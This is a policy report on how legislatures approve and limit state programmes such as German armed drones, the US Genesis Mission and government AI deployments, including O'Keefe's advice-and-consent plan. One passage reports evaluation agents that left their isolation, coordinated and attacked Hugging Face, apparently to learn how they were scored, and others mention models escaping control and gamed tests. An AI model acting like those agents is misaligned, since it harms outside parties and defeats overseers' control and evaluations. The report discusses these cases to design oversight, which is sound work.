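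On 6 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the committee approved about €152 million for arming the drones. Army Recognition (2022) reports that this would buy 140 missiles for five aircraft, including 60 for training. The government could use them in combat only with the Bundestag's explicit consent. According to Overt Defense (2022), the resolution also required operators to work in the area where the drones flew, and it required the government to draft binding rules of use for two committees to approve.

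Much of this looks like coalition bargaining. At first only the Greens and the Left opposed armed drones, according to Site36 (2022), while the Social Democrats supported their coalition partner's plans. The Social Democrats later turned against arming drones, but then both they and the Greens accepted it in the agreement for the next coalition, which the Social Democrats led. In the meantime, the parties' partners and the war in Europe had changed, while the aircraft and the ethics of killing by remote control had changed little.

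Still, the members bargained about real dangers. The defence committee had held a public hearing on the law and ethics of armed drones in 2014, and the 2022 conditions dealt with who would fire the missiles, where and under what rules. The delay of nearly four years was a check by this report's definition, whatever the members' motives. The Social Democrats might have blocked the missiles in cabinet even without the committee. But because the missiles needed separate approval, a government that wanted them had to win enough votes again.

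Members have since used the same power to slow a much larger purchase. In February 2026 the committee approved €536 million for Germany's first attack drones, from the start-ups Helsing and Stark Defence (AFP, *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing*, 2026). It also cut the ceiling for later orders from €4.3 billion to €2 billion, according to DroneXL (2026). Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* calls this "control-by-instalment", because the ministry must return to the committee before expanding the programme.

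The campaign group IMI (2026) complained that there was hardly any political debate about buying weapons designed purely for attack, and that discussion focused instead on whether they worked. The left-wing newspaper junge Welt, citing Der Spiegel, reported that when a further contract, with Rheinmetall, was due before the committee, members did not yet know the prices or quantities. The right to approve each contract is a much weaker check if members receive the details just before the vote.

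### Which drafting choices worked

| Limit | What the drafters restricted | Who could detect a breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1992 | An act: exploding a nuclear weapon underground | Foreign governments and scientists with seismic instruments, except perhaps for very small or muffled explosions | No American tests, though the ban lapsed in 1998 |
| TIA, 2003 | A named programme, its successors and its components, with a secret exemption | Mainly officials and members with security clearance | The office closed, and some projects moved to intelligence agencies |
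| Heron TP, 2018 | An act: flying the drone with weapons | The budget committee, which had to approve the missiles | No missiles until the committee agreed in 2022 |
| Attack drones, 2026 | An amount: €2 billion, with further approvals for expansion | The budget committee | Too early to judge |

The limits on nuclear tests and armed drones held better than the ban on TIA, partly because they restricted an activity rather than a named programme. An agency can rename a programme, split it or hand it to another agency, but an underground nuclear explosion is the same act whoever carries it out. Breaches were also easier to detect. Instruments in other countries can pick up most nuclear explosions, and a missile needs a manufacturer and a contract, whereas a database search leaves little for an outsider to notice. A limit on software would therefore need inspectors or compulsory records as well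 as a good definition.

Defining an activity does not end arguments about its boundaries. In 1995 Exon and other senators tried to remove $50 million for tests with extremely small nuclear yields, but lost by 56 votes to 44, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The American halt also allows experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the United States has carried out 34 of them since 1992. These experiments help maintain the weapons without test explosions, so the exception probably made the halt easier to keep. Congress could also describe this exception in public, unlike the exemption for TIA's tools.

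The cases also favour making permission lapse unless members renew it. Germany's Heron TP drones stayed unarmed unless members voted to arm them, so ministers could not arm them by waiting. Under the American law of 1992, however, the final ban could lapse, and tests by two foreign governments ended it without any decision by Congress. A safer draft would have let a foreign test trigger a new vote in Congress, with the ban staying in force unless members voted to lift it.

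Renewal takes up members' time. The ministry put 40 contracts worth more than €26 billion before the German committee in a single year, according to BMVg's *Haushaltsausschuss genehmigt Beschaffungs- und Entwicklungsprojekte in Höhe von über 4,4 Milliarden Euro*. The company blog Xpert.Digital counts 97 approvals in 2024, or nearly two a week. Members cannot examine each of these as closely as they examined five drones over eight years, and a dangerous purchase costing €20 million would fall below the price threshold for their review. A threshold based on what a system can do would bring fewer routine purchases, such as field kitchens, before the committee and leave more time for weapons.

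## Who has approved today's state-backed AI programmes

President Trump started the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme to speed up science with artificial intelligence, by executive order on 24 November 2025. In June 2026 its director, Darío Gil, was still asking Congress for a law to establish it, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). By then the Department of Energy had set up an office to run the mission, awarded $320 million and invited applications for about $293 million more.

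### Whether the Genesis Mission is frontier AI

The mission's stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. To do this, the department is building a shared platform, which IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* describes as a combination of scientific datasets, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies have promised another $2.5 billion, much of it as computing time and access to their models.

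The Department of Energy chose 297 projects in the first year. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) calls the work "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", but the projects are much narrower than that name suggests. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* lists 12 of the larger ones, which cost an average of about $13 million each. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer model of a fusion device. Fermilab, a physics laboratory, hopes to cut the design time for specialised chips from months to minutes. Researchers in San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold and train models on it.

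None of the 12 is an attempt to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The agencies seem to get such models from the companies, so the Genesis Mission is mainly a large user of AI. But a secret government project to train a frontier model would not appear on a public list of awards.

A programme can be dangerous without training a frontier model. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration will use AI under the mission to speed up the design, testing and certification of nuclear weapons components. Another of the funded scientists, Farren Isaacs of Yale, develops AI that designs synthetic genomes. Riddle (2026) writes in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* that these genomes could lead to new medicines and better crops. Even so, a legislature might reasonably want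 to know who checks the designs.

### How the mission began without a vote

Congress supplied money that the mission used, but the executive took nearly every decision about what the mission would be.

| Date | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A tax and spending law includes money later used for AI in science | Congress |
| November 2025 | A reorganisation creates the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | Department of Energy |
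| 24 November 2025 | An executive order launches the mission | President |
| December 2025 | First awards, $320 million | Department of Energy |
| January 2026 | The department's ordinary budget for 2026 becomes law | Congress and president |
| March 2026 | Call for projects, $293 million | Department of Energy |
| April 2026 | Request for $1.2 billion for the new office | President |
| July 2026 | Nearly 300 projects chosen, and over $5 billion committed | Federal agencies |

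The first awards came about two weeks after the order. The department could pay for them because it already had the July 2025 money and other appropriations for AI in science, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). Zhang (2025) reports in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that Gil appeared before the House Science Committee in the week the department announced the awards. In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, likewise came to the committee to explain the mission's expansion nearly an hour after the government had announced the $5 billion.

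That sum is hard to interpret because agencies can commit only money that Congress has granted them or that they expect it to grant, and they are also contributing data, computers and buildings. Members who voted for a health department's research budget did approve the money, but they may not have known that part of it would go to a programme led by the energy department. Congress paid for the atomic bomb in much the same way, although nobody has hidden the Genesis Mission from members.

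Congress could still stop the mission fairly cheaply. As far as the public record shows, no treaty or single giant contract commits the government to it. The larger awards run for three years and are worth $6 million to $15 million each, according to *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). Ending them early would waste some research and upset some laboratories, but the government would face nothing like the £200 million in damages that kept Britain in the Concorde project.

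The political obstacles to refusing approval are probably growing faster than the legal ones. The Genesis Mission's first round drew applications from all 50 states, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Gil told Axios that the call for projects was about two and a half times larger than the department's next largest. A programme that makes hundreds of small awards can keep supporters in many states, which the Superconducting Super Collider could not do once Texas had won it.

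### The $1.2 billion office

In April 2026 the president asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the new AI and quantum office. FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* reports that the money was for several AI supercomputers. These would have done more than any other part of the plan to give the government its own computing power, and Gil had been especially vocal about the government's lack of it.

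The House Appropriations Committee gave the office no money. Its report does not mention the office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), so it gives no reason, such as danger or cost, for the refusal. But the rest of the committee's bill makes some explanations much more likely than others.

Opposition to AI is the least plausible explanation for the House Appropriations Committee's refusal of $1.2 billion for a new office. The committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* lists "furthering" the president's order on the Genesis Mission among the bill's achievements. The committee gave the department's main programme for scientific computing $1.175 billion, about $70 million more than the president had requested. It also gave the existing Office of Science as a whole, which pays for most of the department's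 basic research, nearly $1.4 billion more than he had requested.

Members may have disliked how the administration wanted to reorganise the department. The budget request proposed six new offices or accounts, and the committee funded only the two that mostly relabelled existing programmes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*. A new fusion office also got nothing, but in that case the committee explained that an existing office could do the work.

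The source of the money may have mattered too. The $1.2 billion was to come from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law, along with $3.5 billion for power stations that can run around the clock. The committee left both transfers out of its bill. It didn't object to reusing that law's money in general, because the bill would move $2.675 billion of it to small nuclear reactors. The members seem to have wanted the money for other uses.

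The Senate had not passed any of the 12 yearly spending bills by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*, so Wilkinson slightly overstates the case in writing that both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion. The Senate's rejection was only a draft that its appropriations committee published that month, which recommends a limit of about $467.8 million in total for Genesis work in three of the department's offices.

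The ceiling is the closest Congress has come to limiting the mission, but it has several gaps. It covers one department out of about 15 agencies. It does not limit company contributions, which are worth more than twice the $1.2 billion that the committees refused. Finally, the figure appears in an explanatory statement, and under the GAO's decision on the energy department's 2025 spending, such a figure is binding only if the law itself refers to it.

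Even so, the refusal has had an effect. By early December the administration had not received the $1.2 billion it wanted for supercomputers, and Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding". Companies have promised computing time, but this only partly replaces the money, since they can withdraw it or set terms. By the definition used here, the refusal is a check on the programme's pace, though a provisional one, because a final budget could still include the money.

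### Whether the mission took money from other research

Some scientists suspected from the start that the department would pay for AI by cutting other work. Soon after the reorganisation, Cho reported fears that officials would carve the new offices out of the Office of Science. One observer, who asked not to be named, told him, "We can't abandon the rest of science."

The most specific accusation comes from a blog post by Granted AI, a company that sells services to grant applicants. According to the post, the department cut its nuclear and particle physics research programmes by roughly a third in the 2026 fiscal year and gave the money to the Genesis Mission. Congress had kept the Office of Science's total budget fairly steady, so if the post is right, members protected the total but the department shifted money within it.

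Gil disputes reports of this kind, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). A company's blog is also weak evidence for such a large cut, so the figure remains unconfirmed.

There is better evidence for the weaker claim that the AI projects displaced other spending. IFP, which is broadly sympathetic to the mission, says that most of the money for the first awards and the first call for projects came from the department's regular appropriations or from research funds that its laboratories control. Within a fixed budget, that money cannot also pay for other work. The displaced work might have been less valuable, and some of the AI projects continue work that the Office of Science was already funding, so "diversion" may be too harsh a word for some of this spending.

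The department's 2027 budget request would have cut biological and environmental research from $854 million to $396 million. The Congressional Research Service quotes the department's justification that the request "reduces lower priority efforts while focusing support on the Genesis Mission". The House committee would restore most of the money. Members can easily resist a shift that the executive announces in a budget request, but they have much less chance to resist one that officials make within an account after the budget has passed.

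Suppose, for example, that Congress grants 100 for research and expects 40 of it to go to physics, but the law sets only the total. The department spends 27 of that 40 on physics and the other 13 on AI. Total spending is still 100, and no member has voted on the change. To prevent it, members would have had to write the 40 into the law, which would have made it harder for officials to respond when a physics project fails or a better one turns up.

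The change can also happen across agencies. Isaacs, the Yale scientist, learned in January 2026 that the federal programme behind one of his grants was ending. He applied to the Genesis Mission because his laboratory already used AI, and won an award. The president's 2027 budget request would cut the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic research, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Liu that he welcomed the Genesis awards but worried about such a large cut alongside them. Scientists who cannot get other grants have a strong reason to add AI to their proposals, whatever balance Congress thinks is right.

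### What members of Congress have been told

The Genesis Mission is far more open than Chevaline or the Manhattan Project. Officials have testified about it in public and published lists of projects, and reporters follow it closely. Gil says he has spent months giving members of both parties demonstrations and technical help.

But members do not have a total cost for the mission. Carl Coe, the energy department's chief of staff, said in April that it had been hard to work out "exactly how much it is we need" and that the number was bigger than people could see. Gil calls the mission a "decade-long endeavor". Members approve the next year's money without a baseline comparable to the one a Dutch minister must record for a large project, so they will find it hard to show in 2030 that the mission has cost more than promised.

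Most of the information also comes from people who want the programme. Coe explained the purpose of the demonstrations: "Sometimes people just need to see it, to feel it". A demonstration can show that a system works on a chosen problem, but members would learn more about its risks from its failures, or from outsiders who had tried to misuse it.

Congress may find it harder to get a second opinion. President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to cooperate with the White House in responding, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. Contractors run most of the energy department's national laboratories, and some of the companies that supply AI to the mission are presumably federal contractors too. A scientist working for a contractor could still tell a committee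 about a problem, but the White House might learn of the committee's question before the scientist had answered it.

The executive order gave the energy secretary until the end of March 2026 to produce a plan for protecting the mission's data from cyberattack, and until the summer to show that the platform could do something useful. These requirements are sensible, but the president set them and can change or drop them, so they don't give Congress any control over the programme.

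### The December deadline and the new majority

In December 2026 the energy department was running on a stopgap law that kept its spending at the 2026 level until the 11th. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported that, as of 3 December, Congress had agreed on neither a full budget nor an extension. Another stopgap looked inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

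Stopgap funding suits neither side of the argument about the Genesis Mission very well. It lets the department continue projects it has started, but it would not normally provide $1.2 billion for a new purpose. The White House can ask for exceptions, and it sent Congress a list of them in November. Press coverage of the list has focused on missile defence, submarines and wildfires.

The length of the next stopgap matters more than usual because Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the administration has suggested an extension to 31 March and that some Democrats prefer February. Either date would leave the 2027 budget to the new majority. Senator Patty Murray wants that, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

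Murray, who asked for the GAO's inquiry into the energy department's spending, is the leading Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee. If she becomes chair, she could remove a budget line from the spending bill before it reaches the floor, as David Hobson did with the nuclear bunker bomb.

The new majority will find it easier to refuse money than to impose rules. Trump can veto a law that restricts the mission, but the office cannot get the $1.2 billion unless both chambers pass it.

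Democrats probably do not want to use this power against the Genesis Mission. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker, has named health spending and tariffs as his priorities, and other Democrats want to restrict money for the war in Iran. Coe said in April that "fiscal hawks" in both parties supported the mission. He has an interest in saying so, but the House committee's bill supports his claim. A legislature controlled by the president's opponents is freer to refuse him, but members of the new majority also have laboratories and universities in their states.

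### Larger American proposals

The Pentagon has asked for far more than the energy department. Its 2027 request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, about 38 times the sum for the AI and quantum office. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* does not specify what the infrastructure would run. Computers on that scale could run ordinary military software or train frontier models, and a member of Congress would need to know which before voting.

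The Pentagon wanted this money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority without a filibuster. It argued that reconciliation gives it more flexibility for large one-off investments. Members of Congress would vote once on a $350 billion package, of which AI infrastructure would be about an eighth. The opposition would lose the power to delay that senators used against the supersonic airliner in 1970.

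Money granted this way can also outlast the Congress that granted it. The reconciliation law of July 2025 gave the National Nuclear Security Administration $115 million for AI, available until 2029. Members elected in 2026 and 2028 would have to pass a new law to take it back.

Appropriators in both chambers resisted the Pentagon's funding strategy. The House committee called it "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that recurring purchases belong in the yearly budget. The Senate committee proposed to move nearly $69 billion of the requested defence money into regular appropriations. By late 2026 the chief Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel thought Congress had run out of time to pass a reconciliation bill. The committees were defending their own control over money, a motive that can support a legislative check even when members don't understand AI.

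In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress set up to study the two countries' rivalry, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. The Genesis Mission is a separate programme that the president launched to speed up science, though people have compared it to the Manhattan Project too.

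The commission's plan would have given members a vote on whether the programme should exist, which they never had with the Genesis Mission. But it also included broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, which would have made each later refusal more expensive.

### Europe and China

The European Union is paying for computers on which companies and researchers may train frontier models. In January 2026 the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, adopted a regulation that lets the EU's joint supercomputing body support "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres meant for training and running advanced models. These centres are closer to frontier AI than most Genesis projects, but the EU would not build the models itself.

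The European Parliament could not have blocked the regulation. The joint body is based on Articles 187 and 188 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which require the Council to consult Parliament but not to follow its opinion. The Council cannot skip this consultation. In 1980 the European Court of Justice annulled a regulation on sweeteners because the Council had not waited for Parliament's opinion. The Council must therefore hear members' objections to a gigafactory, but it does not have to act on them.

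The European Parliament has more power over the money. It decides the EU's yearly budget jointly with the Council, and the long-term budget needs its consent. Gigafactories also need money from national governments and private investors, so a national parliament that controls its government's budget can keep its country out. A refusal would probably move a gigafactory to another country without reducing the number of chips in Europe.

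China's State Council issued the national AI strategy of 2017 and the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. Neither needed a vote of the National People's Congress. The congress votes on the five-year plan, but under the constitution the State Council drafts the plan and carries it out, and delegates approve or reject it as a whole.

A vote on a five-year plan is therefore a weaker test of opinion on AI than the 1992 resolution was of opinion on the Three Gorges dam, because the dam had its own vote. A delegate worried about a state-backed AI laboratory would have to vote against the country's entire economic programme, and nobody could tell from the count why.

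### The programmes against the tests

| Test | Genesis Mission | Pentagon AI infrastructure | EU gigafactories | China's AI plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the decision open? | No vote before it began, but expansion is still open | Yes, it is only a request | Yes, when the Council consulted Parliament | Largely settled before the congress meets |
| Could members refuse? | They can refuse new money | Yes, though in one vote on a huge package | The European Parliament could not | In law, but only the plan as a whole |
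| What did they know? | Many projects, but no total cost | A total, with its uses unclear | A published proposal | A published plan, mostly general aims |
| Did they control continued money? | In part, since other agencies and companies contribute | Less than with yearly appropriations | Shared with the Council, governments and investors | Only through the state budget as a whole |
| Could they set and enforce limits? | A spending ceiling, still in draft | They could attach limits to the money | They could suggest limits | Rarely on a single project |

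None of these programmes is publicly known to involve a government training a frontier model itself. The Pentagon's computers could support such a project, and so could the supercomputers the energy department wanted. If a legislature waits for an official frontier-model programme before taking an interest, it may therefore already have paid for most of the equipment.

### Refusing the cost without examining the danger

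The American committees treated the energy department's AI plans mainly as a budget question. They asked which office should get the money, which law it should come from and whether other research would suffer. The best-known critics outside Congress, such as Ramzanali, also worried about cuts to science. Committees that oversee nuclear weapons may have questioned officials in closed session about using AI in weapons design. But the public record contains no sign that fear of an accident or of misuse led anyone to reduce the $1.2 billion.

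Rejecting a programme because of its cost can still make people safer. A government with fewer supercomputers can do fewer dangerous things with them, whatever the committee's reasons. Congress stopped the Clinch River reactor largely because of its price, and the reactor never made any plutonium. But members who object only to the price have no objection left when the price falls or the budget grows, as happened with Vietnam's railway.

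A spending ceiling also does not distinguish between projects. The Senate committee's ceiling of $467.8 million would cover more than 600 of the smallest Genesis awards, which are worth between $500,000 and $750,000 each. Under that ceiling, the department could fund a tool for designing viruses as readily as one for finding geothermal heat.

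## How an approval could be made to bind an AI programme

The committees that refused the energy department $1.2 billion did not decide which AI systems it could build or what it could use them for. To decide those things, a legislature has to vote on particular systems or activities. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the legal researcher O'Keefe (2026) sets out a detailed plan for such votes. He argues that Congress should approve each AI system before the executive uses it in the work most open to abuse.

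### O'Keefe's proposal

O'Keefe argues that a president who wants to break the law needs help from soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse because of their consciences, their reputations or fear of prison. The government could instead build an AI system that simply obeys, and one system might eventually do the work of an entire department. Since the Senate already confirms the heads of departments, he thinks Congress should also examine the systems that could take over most of their staff's work.

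His plan has seven steps.

1. **Designation.** Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", the functions where it wants extra control. O'Keefe's candidates are criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.
2. **Default ban.** A statute forbids AI in those functions unless Congress specifically permits it. O'Keefe compares this with the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army to enforce domestic law.
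3. **Standing exemptions.** The same statute permits development and testing, and probably also narrow AI systems, which do one limited job.
4. **Prototype.** Congress pays generously for development. Officials brief its committees on progress and ask which tests they want.
5. **Submission.** The president sends Congress a report that describes the system's models, safeguards and test results. It also says who may use the system, for what purposes, and which later changes the government may make.
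6. **Vote.** Congress negotiates, amends the terms and passes an ordinary law that permits this one deployment. The ban stays in force for other systems.
7. **Penalties.** Officials who wilfully break the ban face civil and criminal penalties, as do companies that wilfully help them.

O'Keefe gives the example of a system that combines camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications to find possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. But a government could use it against opponents and spare allies, and defendants find selective prosecution very hard to prove. Under his plan, legislators could refuse the system, or permit it only if an inspector outside the department could read a record of every search.

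O'Keefe prefers a vote on each system because Congress cannot write rules in advance for every choice that engineers make. AI companies guide their models partly through written descriptions of good character, which would be hard to define in a statute. He suggests that members could judge a system's character much as they judge a nominee's at a confirmation hearing. They would have somewhat less evidence to judge by, however, because a nominee has a record of many years, while a new system has mainly test results and may behave differently in use.

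### Choosing what needs approval

O'Keefe's list addresses abuse of state power more than accidents. The Genesis Mission would probably fall outside it, because scientific research is not among his candidates and he expects many agencies to be exempt. His exemption for narrow systems also makes sense mainly if the concern is abuse, since a narrow tool is unlikely to replace enough civil servants to remove the check they provide. But a model that only designs viral genomes could do far more harm by mistake than a chatbot that summarises case files for prosecutors.

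A legislature worried about accidents would need to list other activities, such as training frontier models, designing organisms or running cyberattacks without a person approving each attack. A limit on an activity is harder to evade than a limit on a named programme, as with nuclear tests and armed drones.

Some of these acts are hard to define without a numerical limit, such as an amount of computing power used in training, and developers can then build models that fall just below it. American export controls on AI chips ran into this problem. According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to fall below the export limits. The proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would set two performance levels. It would ban exports of chips above the upper level to China and several other countries, and let Congress review exports of existing chips between the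 two levels. For chips first sold after 1 January 2026, the ban would begin at the lower level, so a company would gain nothing by designing a new chip to fit between them. A law on AI models could likewise set a lower limit for new models.

### Development and testing

O'Keefe exempts testing because officials cannot describe a system to Congress until they have built and tried it. The exemption poses fairly little risk of persecution, his main concern, because officials cannot persecute anyone with a prototype that they don't use on real cases. Drafters would have to stop departments from running a pilot on real suspects and calling it a test, but he thinks they could manage this.

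The exemption is much less safe for accidents. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities, agents built by the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

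O'Keefe's law would not have covered this test, because OpenAI is a private company. But if a government agency had run the same test to prepare a system for a protected use, the exemption would have allowed it. Members would have voted only when the agency wanted to use the system, after the harm had happened.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives further reasons to begin control before deployment. It considers how the US government could reduce the risks if it took direct control of developing AGI, without saying whether it should. While a project is still testing a model internally, a spy could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), or the project's own developers could misuse it. A powerful enough model might escape human control before its training ended. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants checkpoints at which developers must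 show that the next stage is safe, and a board that can refuse to let them train a new model.

If members banned all tests until they had approved the system, they would have little evidence to vote on. A better rule would exempt ordinary tests but require separate permission for those that could harm outsiders, such as hacking tests of the strongest models. Rather than vote on each of these tests, members could pass a law requiring someone outside the project to check that the test is isolated before it begins and to monitor the network while it runs. A duty to report escapes would also help, but it would have done little for Hugging Face, because OpenAI could not report an attack that it did not know its agents had made.

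O'Keefe wants prototype funding to be generous so that companies will take part even though Congress may reject their work. Paying them in advance should also make refusal cheaper, because the government would then owe them little. But a department that expects approval might dismiss its human staff, leaving members to choose between the AI system and having nobody to do the work. Congress could prevent this by forbidding such cuts until after the vote.

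### Evidence from outside the programme

The people who want the system would make the submission, so O'Keefe also proposes a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO). It would do some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on new technology. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) likewise calls for rebuilding the in-house technology staff that Congress lost in 1995.

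CAIRO would have permanent technical experts, with separate staff for each party and some shared staff. The majority would get more money, but the law would protect the minority's share. Some staff would have security clearance, and the office would have secure computers for classified systems. Members of Congress could try out prototypes there. CAIRO might run some tests itself, but it would rely heavily on tests by the executive and outside groups, so its experts would need to recognise badly designed tests. O'Keefe does not want Congress to depend on the government's existing AI testing centre, because that centre belongs to the executive.

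Separate party staffs would give sceptics their own experts, which members outside the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy lacked. These staffs would help less if both parties wanted the programme, since neither would have much reason to pay people to look for problems with it. In that case the shared staff would matter more, especially if they could publish their findings without a party's permission.

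Hastings-Woodhouse relies mainly on people inside the project. Besides the board and the checkpoints, she recommends protected ways for scientists to dissent, emergency pauses, specialised auditors, and a risk team separate from the people who manage the risks. Urgent warnings could follow the model of CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. These channels are valuable because the scientists who work with a model will usually be the first to notice a danger. But her list of recipients for the reports includes the board, chosen executive officials, the auditors and the risk team, and not Congress. In her proposal, Congress's main job is to pass the law that gives the board its authority.

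Such a board is probably a weaker safeguard now than when she proposed it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could no longer protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, as Caputo explains. If the board refused to let the project train a model, the president could probably dismiss its members and appoint others who would allow it. He could not dismiss members of Congress or experts who work only for them, so a decision that must bind a president is safer with the legislature.

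### Calendar reviews and capability triggers

An AI system can change a great deal after legislators approve it. O'Keefe would have the law list the changes that need no new vote, such as maintenance, a better interface and stronger security. The law would also forbid adapting the system for riskier uses. Caputo proposes a comparable rule for agencies, the "material-model-change trigger", which would require a new legal procedure for any update that amounted to changing the rule the system applies.

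A hard case for both is an update that replaces the underlying model but keeps the same screens, users and purposes. The supplier would probably call this maintenance, although the new model might be able to do things nobody tested before Congress voted. Finland's parliament got a second vote on Fennovoima's plant because the company changed the reactor, and a new model is at least as large a change.

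Congress could review the system on fixed dates, or whenever its abilities pass a set level. To compare the two, suppose Congress approves a system with a task length of two hours, meaning that it succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that task length has been doubling roughly every four months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) puts the doubling time at 207 days. If the system follows either trend, its task length after time *t* is 2 × 2^(*t*/*T*) hours, where *T* is the doubling time.

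| | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|
| At approval | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| After six months | 5.7 hours | 3.7 hours |
| After a year | 16 hours | 6.8 hours |

On the faster trend, members who review the system once a year would find it handling tasks eight times as long as when they approved it. Reviews every six months would cut that to just under three times, but members would still have to hold them that often if progress slowed.

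A capability trigger adjusts to the speed of progress, so members would not need to predict which trend would hold. If the approval required a new vote when AI systems reached task lengths of four, eight and sixteen hours, members would vote three times in the first year on the faster trend and once, after about seven months, on the slower one.

Members also need time to act. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends requiring a report well before a system reaches the level at which the project should pause. Suppose members consider a system that can complete sixteen-hour tasks too dangerous, and they need six months to pass a law. They would need the report when the system could complete 5.7-hour tasks on the faster trend, or 8.7-hour tasks on the slower one. If the approval instead covers only systems below the trigger, the government has to keep using the older model until Congress votes, so delay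 does less harm.

However, task length is only a rough guide to danger, because a system that fails at long tasks might still help somebody make a pathogen more infectious. The law would therefore have to name particular abilities, the test for each, and the score that requires a new vote. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that AI companies' own safety rules were often vaguer. For example, xAI had named its tests but not the scores that would lead to action.

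Another trigger is the amount of computing power behind a model. When she wrote, OpenAI's rules called for new tests whenever "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as computing power, had doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. A project whose effective compute grew 64-fold would be tested six times under OpenAI's rules, three times under Anthropic's and twice under Google DeepMind's. Raw computing power is easier for an outsider to check, because it leaves purchase orders and electricity bills, but better algorithms can make a model stronger without additional computing power.

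Who runs the tests matters a great deal. A department that wants to avoid a vote could test seldom, choose easy tests, or make little effort to get the system's best performance. The company that built the model knows it best but wants to keep the contract. CAIRO would have less reason to hide a bad result, but it would need access to the model and experts whom AI companies also want to hire. One workable arrangement would be for the company to run the tests and an outside evaluator, chosen by CAIRO, to repeat a sample. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants Congress to require embedded independent reviewers right away, and such reviewers could repeat the tests.

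Hastings-Woodhouse would combine all three reporting triggers: regular dates, increases in computing power and listed capabilities. A legislature could make an approval expire at whichever came first. The approval would then end by the fixed date even if the department never ran the tests.

### What happens if the legislature does nothing

Under O'Keefe's plan, the government cannot use a system in a protected function if Congress does nothing. The version of the AI OVERWATCH bill that a House committee passed by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 had the opposite default for chips subject to review. The Commerce Department would have to notify two committees at least 30 days before it licensed an export, or 60 days during the summer recess. It could then issue the licence unless Congress passed a joint resolution against the sale, and the president could veto that resolution.

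The bill borrows this procedure from the law on arms sales. Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s and that none has blocked a sale.

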